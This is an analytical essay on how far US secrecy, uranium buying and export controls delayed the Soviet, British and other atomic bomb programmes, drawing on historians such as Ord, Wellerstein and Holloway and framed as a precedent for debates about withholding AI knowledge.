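# Nuclear Proliferation Timelines: What Secrecy and Supply Controls Delayed, and What This Implies for AI

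## What a first bomb takes, what was kept secret, and how delay is measured

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Seven other states have tested one: the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960), China (1964), India (1974), Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006). The historian Alex Wellerstein gives these dates in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Military Science, and lists two more states separately. South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and later dismantled it. Israel has probably had the bomb since the 1960s but has never admitted it. Several other states started work on a bomb but never finished, including Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan.

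American governments tried to slow this spread with two kinds of policy. Secrecy means withholding knowledge by classifying documents, censoring papers and vetting the people who do the work. Supply controls mean withholding materials and equipment through export licences, embargoes, inspection conditions or the buying up of uranium ore. Nine states got the bomb anyway, so neither policy prevented the spread entirely. The open question is how long each policy delayed other states, and which states it delayed most. The Soviet Union was the main rival, the one state able to match the American effort in the 1940s. The others on the list were, to varying degrees, weaker states, with much less money, industry and scientific staff than the two superpowers. If secrecy delayed the weaker states longer than it delayed the main rival, that is relevant to current arguments about what to withhold in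 AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) treats the bomb as a reference case for later technologies, including AI.

Delay has to be estimated, because only elapsed time can be observed. France tested its first bomb nearly 15 years after the United States did. American secrecy explains part of that gap, but so do France's wrecked post-war economy and the fact that for most of those years no French government had decided to build a bomb. Estimating the delay caused by secrecy means estimating when France would have tested without it, which depends on knowing what a first bomb takes and which of those requirements a foreign government was able to withhold.

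### Two routes to fissile material

Every atomic bomb needs fissile material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction: highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Both come from natural uranium, only about 0.7% of which is the useful isotope, uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238.

On the uranium route, a state enriches uranium by raising its share of uranium-235. This isotope is chemically identical to the more common uranium-238, so a plant has to separate the two by repeatedly exploiting the tiny difference in their mass. The wartime American plants relied mainly on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, and electromagnetic separation, which bends beams of charged atoms with magnets. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, came into use later. Once a state has the enriched uranium, a comparatively simple bomb design will work.

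A state taking the plutonium route runs a reactor on natural uranium, and some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The fuel is dangerously radioactive, so the plant has to run by remote control, but reprocessing is still far cheaper than enrichment was in the 1940s. However, a plutonium bomb needs a much harder design, called implosion.

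The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, pursued both routes at once. Ord puts its total spending up to the end of August 1945 at $1.83 billion. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that housed the enrichment plants, received 60% of the money, and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, received 20%. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, accounted for 8%. Ord writes that isotope separation took "about 60%" of the budget, but his cost table shows that share for the whole of Oak Ridge and only about 51% for the three separation plants. By either figure, enrichment took more than half the money. About two thirds of total spending went to building plants and one third to running them. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed some 125,000 people.

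Ord sorts the work into "insight", which is sudden progress by a few very able people, and "grind", which is steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. He warns that a budget understates the importance of insight, because scientists were cheap to pay but no government could have found many more first-rate physicists during the war at any price.

Designing a bomb depends mostly on insight and producing the material mostly on grind, so secrecy roughly protects the design and supply controls the material. But some of the most important ideas of the 1940s were about producing material, and they removed a great deal of grind. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, two émigré physicists in New York, realised in July 1939 that a reactor works better if the uranium sits in separate lumps instead of being mixed evenly through the moderator, the substance that slows the neutrons down. Soviet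 physicists considered only even mixtures and calculated in 1940 that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. On Ord's account, they corrected this only after espionage in 1943 showed them that the Americans and British were using natural uranium. The centrifuge is a similar case. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on it during the war, but small groups later made it work with fairly minor changes, at roughly fifty times the efficiency of the other methods.

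A secret can be well kept and hard to rediscover without delaying a rival's first bomb. Suppose a state works on material and design side by side, and needs *M* years for the material and *D* years for the design. Its first bomb arrives after max(*M*, *D*) years. If *M* = 6 and *D* = 3, secrecy that adds two years to the design work causes no delay, because the design is still finished a year before the plutonium. Secrecy about reactors that adds two years to *M* delays the bomb by two years, and so does an embargo on reactor parts that has the same effect. Real programmes are messier, partly because what scientists learn about the material changes the design, but the point still holds.

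### Withholding knowledge, 1939–1946

Secrecy about the bomb began with scientists. German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. In February 1939 Szilard began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their results on fission. The French group under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published anyway, in March and April, and its second paper showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began a secret project immediately afterwards.

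Szilard had more success in 1940 at persuading physicists to withhold their results. American physicists settled on an arrangement, described in Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, in which an author sent a paper to a journal to establish the date of the discovery, and the journal delayed publishing it. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit turned this into a formal review of papers on fission. He did so without any order from the government, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

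Two of the withheld papers are the earliest cases in which we can examine how much delay secrecy caused. One reported that graphite would make an excellent moderator. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Ord is more doubtful, with reason, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review*, a leading American journal, in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed it. The other paper, written by Louis Turner of Princeton in May 1940, explained how a reactor could make plutonium. By Ord's dates, the Germans worked out the same idea in July 1940 and the British early in 1941, while the Soviets learned of it from spies in 1943. Withholding Turner's paper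 can therefore have delayed Germany very little. It may have delayed the Soviet Union a good deal more, but Soviet scientists took three years to pick up a related American paper that was published openly, so they might not have noticed Turner's promptly either.

Secrecy can also reveal that a project exists. Ord recounts that Soviet physicists inferred an American bomb project because well-known names had disappeared from the journals. If that led the Soviet Union to start its own project earlier than it otherwise would have, the delay from withholding publications was negative.

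Within the wartime project, secrecy relied mainly on compartmentalization, which meant that people received only the information they needed for their own task. Quist traces the practice to civilian science administrators, who adopted it in 1940 to persuade the armed services that professors could keep a secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, usually gets the blame because he enforced it so strictly. Quist also records that compartmentalization significantly delayed the Americans' own work in at least one instance.

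The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed the largest secret, that an atomic bomb could work. Quist calls it the first "declassification" of atomic information. Until then, no government could be sure that a bomb would work at a price it could afford, and any that tried to build one might lose all the money it committed. Ord compares this to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. After Hiroshima, a government could still fail to build a bomb, but it knew that one could be built. The bombing of Nagasaki showed that plutonium worked too.

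Days later the War Department published an official history of the project, which Groves had commissioned from the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the US Energy Department's account, OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, officials expected that releasing selected information would make the rest easier to protect. Thousands of people were about to go home and talk, and the Smyth Report set the limits of what they could say. In the foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more would face penalties under the Espionage Act.

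Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up tests for what the report could include. One set concerned usefulness to readers and to American scientists. Another allowed facts that competent scientists already knew or could guess. A third allowed facts that had no real bearing on bomb production, or that a small group could discover for itself within a year. They defined that group as fifteen people, at most five of them senior, working in a well-equipped college laboratory. They were thus judging secrecy by the delay it would cause, and saw little point in keeping a fact secret if that would delay such a group by less than a year.

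The Smyth Report contained mostly nuclear physics, along with general accounts of isotope separation, reactors and plutonium. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, went through the correspondence on the chapter about Los Alamos, the bomb-design laboratory, and found that the censors had removed the ordnance work, all mention of implosion, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Hanford, with a fifth of the project's resources, got two paragraphs. Groves argued for cutting the metallurgy and chemistry because the average scientist could hardly do such work without supplies that he would not be able to get. This argument combines the two kinds of barrier, since Groves withheld knowledge in fields where he thought a lack of materials would stop people anyway.

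People still disagree about how much the Smyth report gave away. Elyse Graham's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, argues that the report's stress on physics misled readers, since the hard part lay in the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy that Smyth left out. *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel, instead reads the report as the plain statement of limits that Groves had said it was. They disagree more about the report's intent than its effect. Ord judges that it would have greatly helped many other programmes but was of little use to the Soviets, whose spies had already supplied much of it. Soviet readers did learn something from one edit, however. The first printing mentioned a problem with reactors that the censors had meant to suppress, and a later printing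 dropped the sentence. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

After the war, Tolman chaired a committee of project scientists on what to release next. They did not believe that hiding scientific information could help American security in the long run. According to Quist, they accepted that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but predicted that such control would weaken the country disastrously over about twenty years. Their procedures led to the release of about 500 documents by the end of 1946.

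Congress instead chose broad secrecy. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law left basic science free and restricted only the related technology, but nobody could find a workable line between the two, and news of Soviet espionage broke while Congress was deliberating. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, signed that August, created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covers all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decides that publication would do no harm. Such information is "born classified", as classification officers put it, meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without an official having to classify it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States carried penalties up to death. The Act also barred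 any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed. This excluded even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

### Atoms for Peace, 1953–1956

Controls on Restricted Data stayed about this tight for some seven years. At the end of 1952, reactor technology was still a military secret and a government monopoly. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium and fissile material to an international agency, for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity supply. The speech gave the Atoms for Peace policy its name and led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

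Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes the self-interested motives behind Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower was overseeing a huge build-up of nuclear weapons and wanted a better image abroad. His aides looked for a size of donation that the United States could easily spare and the Soviets would struggle to match. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted American firms to invest in reactors, which they could hardly do without seeing the designs. These plans required a looser law, which Congress passed in August 1954. By February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports, fully declassified about a third and opened about another quarter to engineers in industry with a limited clearance.

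The most public release came at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955. The IAEA counts 38 governments, 1,067 papers and 1,428 participants. *Industrial Use of Atom*, a newspaper dispatch from the time, reports that the American delegation gave the conference president, Homi Bhabha, eight volumes of technical information, including one with details of six types of reactor. Bhabha also led India's atomic energy programme. Krige adds that the visitors were gathering intelligence as well as exchanging results, since everyone could judge how far the others had got.

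Weapon design and enrichment stayed secret, but from 1955 much of the knowledge needed for the plutonium route was in the open literature, because reactors built for research or electricity also make plutonium. Under the same policy, the United States distributed highly enriched uranium for research reactors in lots too small for a bomb.

### Withholding materials and equipment

Supply controls agreed among many states came much later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These states promise not to help anyone else get a bomb. Every other member promises not to make or acquire one and accepts safeguards, which are IAEA inspections and accounts of its civilian nuclear material. In exchange,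 the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. South Africa joined in 1991, and France and China in 1992.

The treaty also allows members to sell fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, only if safeguards will apply to the material in the receiving country. The treaty does not specify which equipment this covers, so a group of exporting states began meeting in 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. They published it in 1974. Diplomats call it a trigger list because selling anything on it triggers the demand for safeguards.

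India tested a device in May 1974 using plutonium it had made with civilian supplies from abroad, and the main exporters concluded that the trigger list was too weak. Seven of them, including France, which was then outside the treaty, met in London the following year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, adopted the idea of a trigger list and added conditions. Buyers had to renounce explosive use, guard the material and get consent before passing it on, and sellers were to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992 the members extended the rules to dual-use goods, which are ordinary industrial products that can also be used in a weapons programme, and agreed to supply non-nuclear states only if they accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them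 through its own export licences, some more strictly than others.

Secrecy was strictest between 1946 and about 1954, and supplier states began to coordinate their controls only in the 1970s, so the effects of the two can be partly separated. The Soviet and British programmes ran under the strictest secrecy, before any supplier group existed. France, Israel and China worked in the years between, when reactor science was opening up and there were few common rules on exports. Pakistan and North Korea faced organised supply controls when far more of the knowledge was public.

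Secrecy and supply controls cannot be cleanly separated. The 1946 Act that created Restricted Data also banned exports of fissile material and required a licence to export uranium or thorium. The United States and Britain had also set out to buy up the world's uranium, and Ord estimates that they held about 90% of the high-grade ore by the end of the war. The Soviet Union therefore faced both secrecy and a supply control. Later programmes also faced some secrecy, because weapon design and enrichment remained Restricted Data.

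### Three ways to count the years

Calendar lag is the time from the first American test to a state's own first bomb. Its advantage is that it needs only two dates. It runs from about 4 years for the Soviet Union to 61 for North Korea, but these figures are a poor measure of how difficult it was to build a bomb. North Korea, for example, did not exist as a state until 1948.

Project duration is the time from a state's political decision to build a bomb to its first bomb. The political scientist Jacques Hymans has used this measure to compare programmes. It leaves out the years in which nobody was trying to build a bomb. France tested its first bomb on 13 February 1960, a calendar lag of 14 years and 7 months. Historians commonly date the French decision to a meeting that the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, held in the last days of December 1954. That gives a project duration of 6 years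 if we subtract calendar years, or just over 5 if we count by the day. A writer could therefore use the 15-year figure to argue that American secrecy held France back, or the 5-year figure to argue that it hardly mattered.

Delay is the difference between when a state got the bomb and when it would have got it without the secrecy or control in question, so neither figure measures it. Delay can be much shorter than the project duration, because building reactors and plants takes years even for people who have all the drawings. In principle, it can also be longer. If secrecy makes a bomb look so uncertain or expensive that a government puts off the decision to build one, the project duration doesn't include the years lost before the project starts.

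The start and end dates of a bomb programme can also be hard to fix. Governments often move towards a bomb gradually, approving reactors and design studies one at a time, each with a civilian justification. Mendès France's meeting left so much undecided that one could equally date the French programme from April 1958, when a later prime minister, Félix Gaillard, signed the order to prepare a test. Counted from then, the French bomb took less than two years. Similarly, the American bomb took almost six years from the first government committee in October 1939, but just under three from September 1942, when Groves took over and the money arrived.

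A test gives a date for a state's first bomb, but not every state tests as soon as it is ready. Israel has never acknowledged a test, so any date for its first bomb is a judgement based on intelligence reports and leaks. Pakistan tested in 1998, but Wellerstein notes that it probably had weapons much earlier. India exploded a device in 1974 but called it peaceful and did not turn it into a weapon at the time, so its calendar lag is 29 years if that device counts as a bomb and much longer if it doesn't. It is reasonable to use the date of the first test if there was one and there is no sign of an earlier weapon, and to give a range otherwise.

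Evidence about delay has to come from inside the programmes, and the most useful kind is a record of what people were waiting for. If the designers had finished but the plutonium had not arrived, secrecy about design was not delaying that state then. Sudden changes are also informative, such as when a spy's report redirects a laboratory or a foreign partner withdraws midway. Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence because there are so few cases, and they differ in wealth, decade and how badly the government wanted a bomb. They also differ in tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from a practitioner and cannot get from documents. A state that lacks this knowledge can appear to have been delayed by secrecy even if it has every relevant paper.

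In an interview reported in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein said it was unclear that secrecy did much more than "slow things down a little bit". Ord cites common estimates that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, which would mean that better-kept secrets could have delayed the Soviet Union, the strongest competitor, by about that long. How much such a delay matters depends on what a government does with the time. Neither Wellerstein nor Ord gives a comparable figure for weaker states.

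## The Soviet Union: the main rival, 1942–1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The project took nearly seven years counting from September 1942, when Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible, or four years and nine days counting from 20 August 1945, when he made the bomb the state's first priority. Soviet spies delivered much of their information before the later date, at a time when hardly anyone in Moscow could use it, which makes it harder to estimate how much time they saved.

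### From a laboratory to a crash programme

The Soviet Union had excellent nuclear physicists before it had a bomb project. The historian David Holloway describes their early work in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). By 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of fissile material rather than tons. Their calculation relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee physicist in England, had published after wondering whether he should. Germany invaded in June 1941, before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish, and most of the work stopped.

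That autumn Moscow received a summary of the MAUD report, in which a British committee had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and the intelligence services, suspected a trap because the material seemed too good. A year later Stalin received separate information about German work on a bomb, and on 28 September 1942 he signed the order for a study. Igor Kurchatov led it from early 1943. Ord estimates that about 20 scientists and 30 support staff worked on it that year. The effort was still small in May 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed at most a thousand people, about as many as the failed German project.

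Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria and a directorate to build the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense, though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951.

Reed and Kramish (1996), in *Trinity at Dubna*, give the later dates, which they collected at a reunion of Soviet bomb-makers. Kurchatov's experimental reactor, F-1, achieved a chain reaction on 25 December 1946. The first production reactor, at Mayak in the southern Urals, started up on 10 June 1948. Chemists there received the first irradiated fuel that December and had enough plutonium for one bomb by the end of June 1949. Deliveries continued into August, trial assembly began on 18 August, and the test took place on 29 August. These dates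 leave room for only a much shorter shutdown of the production reactor than the year-long one that Holloway attributes to faults.

The Soviet Union took 32 months to go from its first chain reaction to its first bomb, compared with 31 for the United States. The Soviets had planned to move faster. Kurchatov had first promised bombs in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would be late.

### What the spies delivered

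Ord lists the main deliveries by date. Set beside the state of the project at the time, they look like this:

| Date | Source | What Moscow learned | The Soviet project at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross | The British finding that a bomb was feasible | Halted by the invasion |
| Early 1942 | Several | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb | Still halted |
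| March 1943 | Klaus Fuchs (uncertain) | Reactors can run on natural uranium, and they make plutonium for bombs | About 50 people |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall | A description of the implosion bomb | Still a laboratory effort |
| February 1945 | Donald Maclean (uncertain) | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium | At most about 1,000 people |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass | Details of some implosion components | Crash programme under way |
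| October 1945 | Klaus Fuchs | A very detailed account of the implosion bomb | Crash programme under way |

Cairncross was private secretary to a British minister. Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme, moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Hall, also a physicist, and Greenglass, a machinist, worked there too. None of them needed much persuading. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money, and for most of this period the Soviet Union was an ally of the United States and Britain.

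Some of the dates are uncertain. In his table, Ord dates Moscow's first news of implosion to March 1945, from an unnamed source, but in his notes on individual spies he writes that Hall described the bomb five months earlier. The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates Fuchs's description to June 1945 instead of October. One may be the date he handed it over and the other the date it reached the scientists. The list is also probably incomplete. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, about seventy years later (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019), and exactly what he passed on is still unclear.

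The deliveries of March 1943 pointed Kurchatov to the plutonium route. He learned from those of 1944–45 how to make a bomb from plutonium, and that plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission. Spontaneous fission was a serious complication, and Soviet scientists could not have measured it themselves because they had no plutonium.

Soviet secrecy slowed the use of the stolen information. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where it came from, so he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in seminars, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which draws on Holloway's work. His colleagues then did the research themselves. Some believed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for uncanny intuition. His superiors also did not fully trust the stolen data and made their scientists reproduce it, according to the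 Encyclopedia of Military Science. Espionage therefore helped the Soviets more by steering them away from dead ends than by sparing them the research itself.

Soviet espionage was much better at getting designs than skills. Vladimir Barkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in wartime London, said at the Dubna reunion that practical details of reprocessing and metallurgy had been virtually impossible to steal. Liya Sokhina, a chemist at Mayak, recalled that her plant's process was supposed to purify plutonium by a factor of a million but managed only 860. The chemists had to develop the process again from scratch, with university laboratory equipment and no shielding. This lack of tacit knowledge cannot have delayed the Soviet Union for very long, because the whole period from the first irradiated fuel to enough plutonium for a bomb lasted about six months.

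American secrecy itself revealed information in two cases. In 1940, Soviet physicists noticed that names were missing from American journals, but this seems to have done little to speed up the Soviet bomb. The state took no serious step for another two years, and Holloway attributes that step to information about Germany. The censors' removal of a sentence about reactor poisoning from the second edition of the Smyth Report may have mattered more. Reactor poisoning is a build-up of fission products that absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. The Mayak reactor started up with enough margin to overcome it, and Reed and Kramish report that Kurchatov had been warned. He may have learned of the problem from the deletion or from a spy.

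### The attempt to corner uranium

Soviet leaders worried more about getting uranium than about the physics. Holloway says that in August 1945 they did not know where they would get it. Before the war uranium had few uses beyond yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had prospected for it. The Soviet Union had about five tonnes. A graphite reactor needs about 50 tonnes to run at all, and the one at Mayak took 150.

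Groves had seen the opportunity early. Through the Combined Development Trust, the United States and Britain bought ore abroad, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts their share at 97% of the world's known uranium, while Ord's figure is 90% for high-grade ore. They also denied the Soviets what they could in Germany. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory about to pass into the Soviet occupation zone, and Groves ordered American aircraft to bomb a plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal.

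They missed one store of uranium, hidden in the town of Neustadt. A Soviet mission that included Khariton found it after going to Germany in May 1945. Holloway gives the amount as a hundred tons of oxide, and Reed and Kramish as 45 tonnes of uranium. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find had saved a year in building the first reactor. Ord writes that the year was saved on "their first plutonium reactor", which suggests that the bomb came a year sooner, but Holloway, who interviewed Khariton, is clear that Kurchatov meant the experimental reactor.

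The monopoly then failed because uranium turned out to be fairly common. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains along the German–Czech border. More than 250 teams searched the Soviet Union itself and eventually found 50 deposits. Much of the ore was poor, often containing 1 or 2% uranium, while the best ore under Western control contained more than 50%. The Soviets made up the difference with labour. In 1951 about half of the project's 600,000 people were searching for or mining uranium, some 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe.

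The Encyclopedia of Military Science names the supply of raw materials as the main limit on the date of the first Soviet bomb, and Gordin agrees that the shortage hampered the project significantly, but neither estimates how long it delayed the bomb. The bomb came about two years after Kurchatov's original target. The shortage cannot account for all of that delay, since the target was optimistic and the project also had trouble with its reactor and its chemistry. It seems plausible that the shortage delayed the bomb by about a year, mostly in 1945 and 1946, before the new mines were producing much.

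### Estimating the time that spying saved

The historian Richard Rhodes, on whom Ord relies, takes the upper end of the usual estimate of one to two years, mainly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943, 29 months before they would have read about it in the Smyth Report of August 1945. Rhodes counts most of those 29 months as time saved on the bomb, which seems generous. Kurchatov's group did use the time, and began designing a production reactor in the spring of 1945, but it could not have built one with five tonnes of uranium and a few hundred people.

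The Nuclear Museum's *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (2014) gives a higher estimate, saying that the spies sped up the project by "several years", but does not explain how. The physicists who built the bomb resented such claims. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) reject the idea that the intelligence services, and not the scientists, were responsible for it. The physicists had their own credit to defend, so the testimony of Barkovsky, a former spy, carries more weight. He had reason to exaggerate the role of intelligence, but he told the Dubna meeting that it had saved time without playing the most important role.

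Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design for the first Soviet bomb because they were under pressure to be quick. The first bomb of Soviet design was tested on 24 September 1951 and yielded about 40 kilotons, against 22 for the copy. If we treat 1951 as the date when Soviet designers would have been ready without help, the stolen design saved about two years. A uranium bomb was the obvious alternative because it needs no implosion, but it could not have been ready before 1951 either, since Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until then.

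Neither clue is conclusive. The designers of the 1951 bomb had already built one and had read Fuchs's material, so without spies they might have needed longer. But they had also spent years on the copy, and its success made their own design less urgent, which may have delayed it. Whether the stolen design brought the first bomb forward depends on how quickly they could have designed one from scratch. Khariton's design laboratory opened in the spring of 1946 and the plutonium was ready in mid-1949, so they had about three years to produce a design without delaying the bomb. Los Alamos had needed a little over two. If Khariton's team could have done it in at most a year more than that, the stolen design saved them work but did not make the bomb arrive any sooner.

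These savings cannot be added together, because much of the work ran in parallel. Adding two years for the plutonium route, two for the design and one for the German uranium would wrongly put an unaided Soviet bomb in 1954. Suppose that without the German uranium the plutonium would have been ready in mid-1950, and that without the stolen design the designers would have finished in mid-1951. Losing the uranium alone would then have delayed the bomb by one year, and losing the design alone by two. Losing both would also have delayed it by only two, because the plutonium would have been ready a year before the design.

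Individual spies' contributions also overlapped. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all reported on the same weapon, so the Soviet Union might have lost very little if one of them had been caught.

A reasonable estimate is that much better American secrecy could have delayed the Soviet bomb by another one to two years, mostly by protecting its design. The secrecy the Americans actually achieved seems to have delayed it by only months, mainly because the spies could not get some of the know-how. The ore monopoly probably caused a longer delay.

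### What Hiroshima gave away

Arguably, the secret that mattered most was that an atomic bomb would work, rather than how to build one. Carnegie Corporation of New York notes that Stalin, Beria and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov were well informed about the Manhattan Project on the eve of the first American test and still felt no urgency. They had the MAUD report, the plutonium route and an account of implosion, but their project had at most about a thousand people. Within two weeks of the American bombing of Hiroshima, the project became the Soviet state's first priority. On this view, spies had supplied the instructions, but Stalin did not commit the money until the bombing showed him that the weapon worked.

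The timing and Beria's distrust of his own agents both fit this view well. An earlier decision also saves more time than an earlier design, because it brings forward the mines, the reactors and the laboratories together. If Stalin had waited another year to be sure, the bomb would probably have come about a year later.

Hiroshima showed Soviet leaders in August 1945 that a bomb worked, but it also threatened them, and the Soviet record is not enough to fully separate the two effects. Holloway thinks the bombing came as a political shock. Stalin knew about the American bomb but seems not to have expected its use on Japan, and the explosion was larger than his agents had forecast. According to three Soviet memoirs, he said at the Potsdam conference, before Hiroshima, that the project would have to speed up because the Americans would use the bomb to shape the post-war settlement. If the memoirs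 are right, he was already responding to American power before there was public evidence that a bomb worked.

Proof that an atomic bomb was feasible probably brought the Soviet decision forward by more than any single document did. But the United States could keep that feasibility secret only until it used the bomb.

### What the Americans expected

American forecasts show how much time well-informed people thought secrecy and ore control would buy.

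| Who | When | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace (1952–55) |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years (1951) |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in secret (1960–65) |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years (1951) |
| Intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
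| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Every date in the table is too late. According to *When the world's at stake* in War on the Rocks, President Truman was even further off, as he thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates and were more wrong. Physicists such as Szilard, Bethe and Seitz thought the physics mattered most, and many of them knew from before the war that Soviet physicists were good. Groves thought the real secret was industry and logistics. He also knew how much uranium he had secured, which most of the others did not. He was right about what would slow the Soviets down. But he had a low opinion of their engineers, seems not to have accounted for their spies, and did not foresee that Stalin would force a ruined economy to fund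 a bomb regardless of the harm to the population. The physicists came closer partly by luck, because they gave little weight to obstacles that turned out to be real.

The CIA's analysts had the best chance of correctly predicting when the Soviet Union would build a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how their estimates grew more precise but less accurate between 1946 and 1949. They based these estimates on the supply of uranium ore, which pre-war geological surveys suggested was scarce in the Soviet Union. The West had also restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment since 1946. The analysts concluded that these shortages cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from German scientists or espionage. As late as 1950, they did not believe that espionage had helped at all.

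The analysts also had evidence to the contrary. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* recounts that in December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that his factory had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Pure metallic calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. According to Steury, this meant the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts agreed that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they then set that evidence aside because a project of that size did not fit their estimate of Soviet ore supplies.

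American experience was quite a good timetable for the Soviet program, although Steury blames the failure partly on its use. In the same June 1947 report, the analysts assumed that at best the Soviets had just started a small reactor like the American one of December 1942. They added the 31 months that the Americans had needed to get from that reactor to a bomb, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date. But F-1 had been running since Christmas 1946. Adding 31 months to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the test.

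## Britain: an ally cut off, 1941–1958

Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, in the Monte Bello Islands off Australia. It had been a partner in the Manhattan Project, and the man who led its bomb design had worked at Los Alamos. But Britain took nearly five years and nine months from its formal decision in January 1947, while the Soviet Union took four years from August 1945. The American cut-off of 1946 may explain part of the difference, but Britain also spent far less than the Soviet Union and started with little knowledge of how to make plutonium.

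### From the MAUD report to the Quebec Agreement

Britain began the war ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons. A government committee, code-named MAUD, paid for research at four universities and at the chemical company ICI. Its reports of July 1941 concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Fakley writes in *The British Mission* that the committee gave plutonium little attention, partly because it doubted that a plutonium bomb would work and partly because producing plutonium looked expensive.

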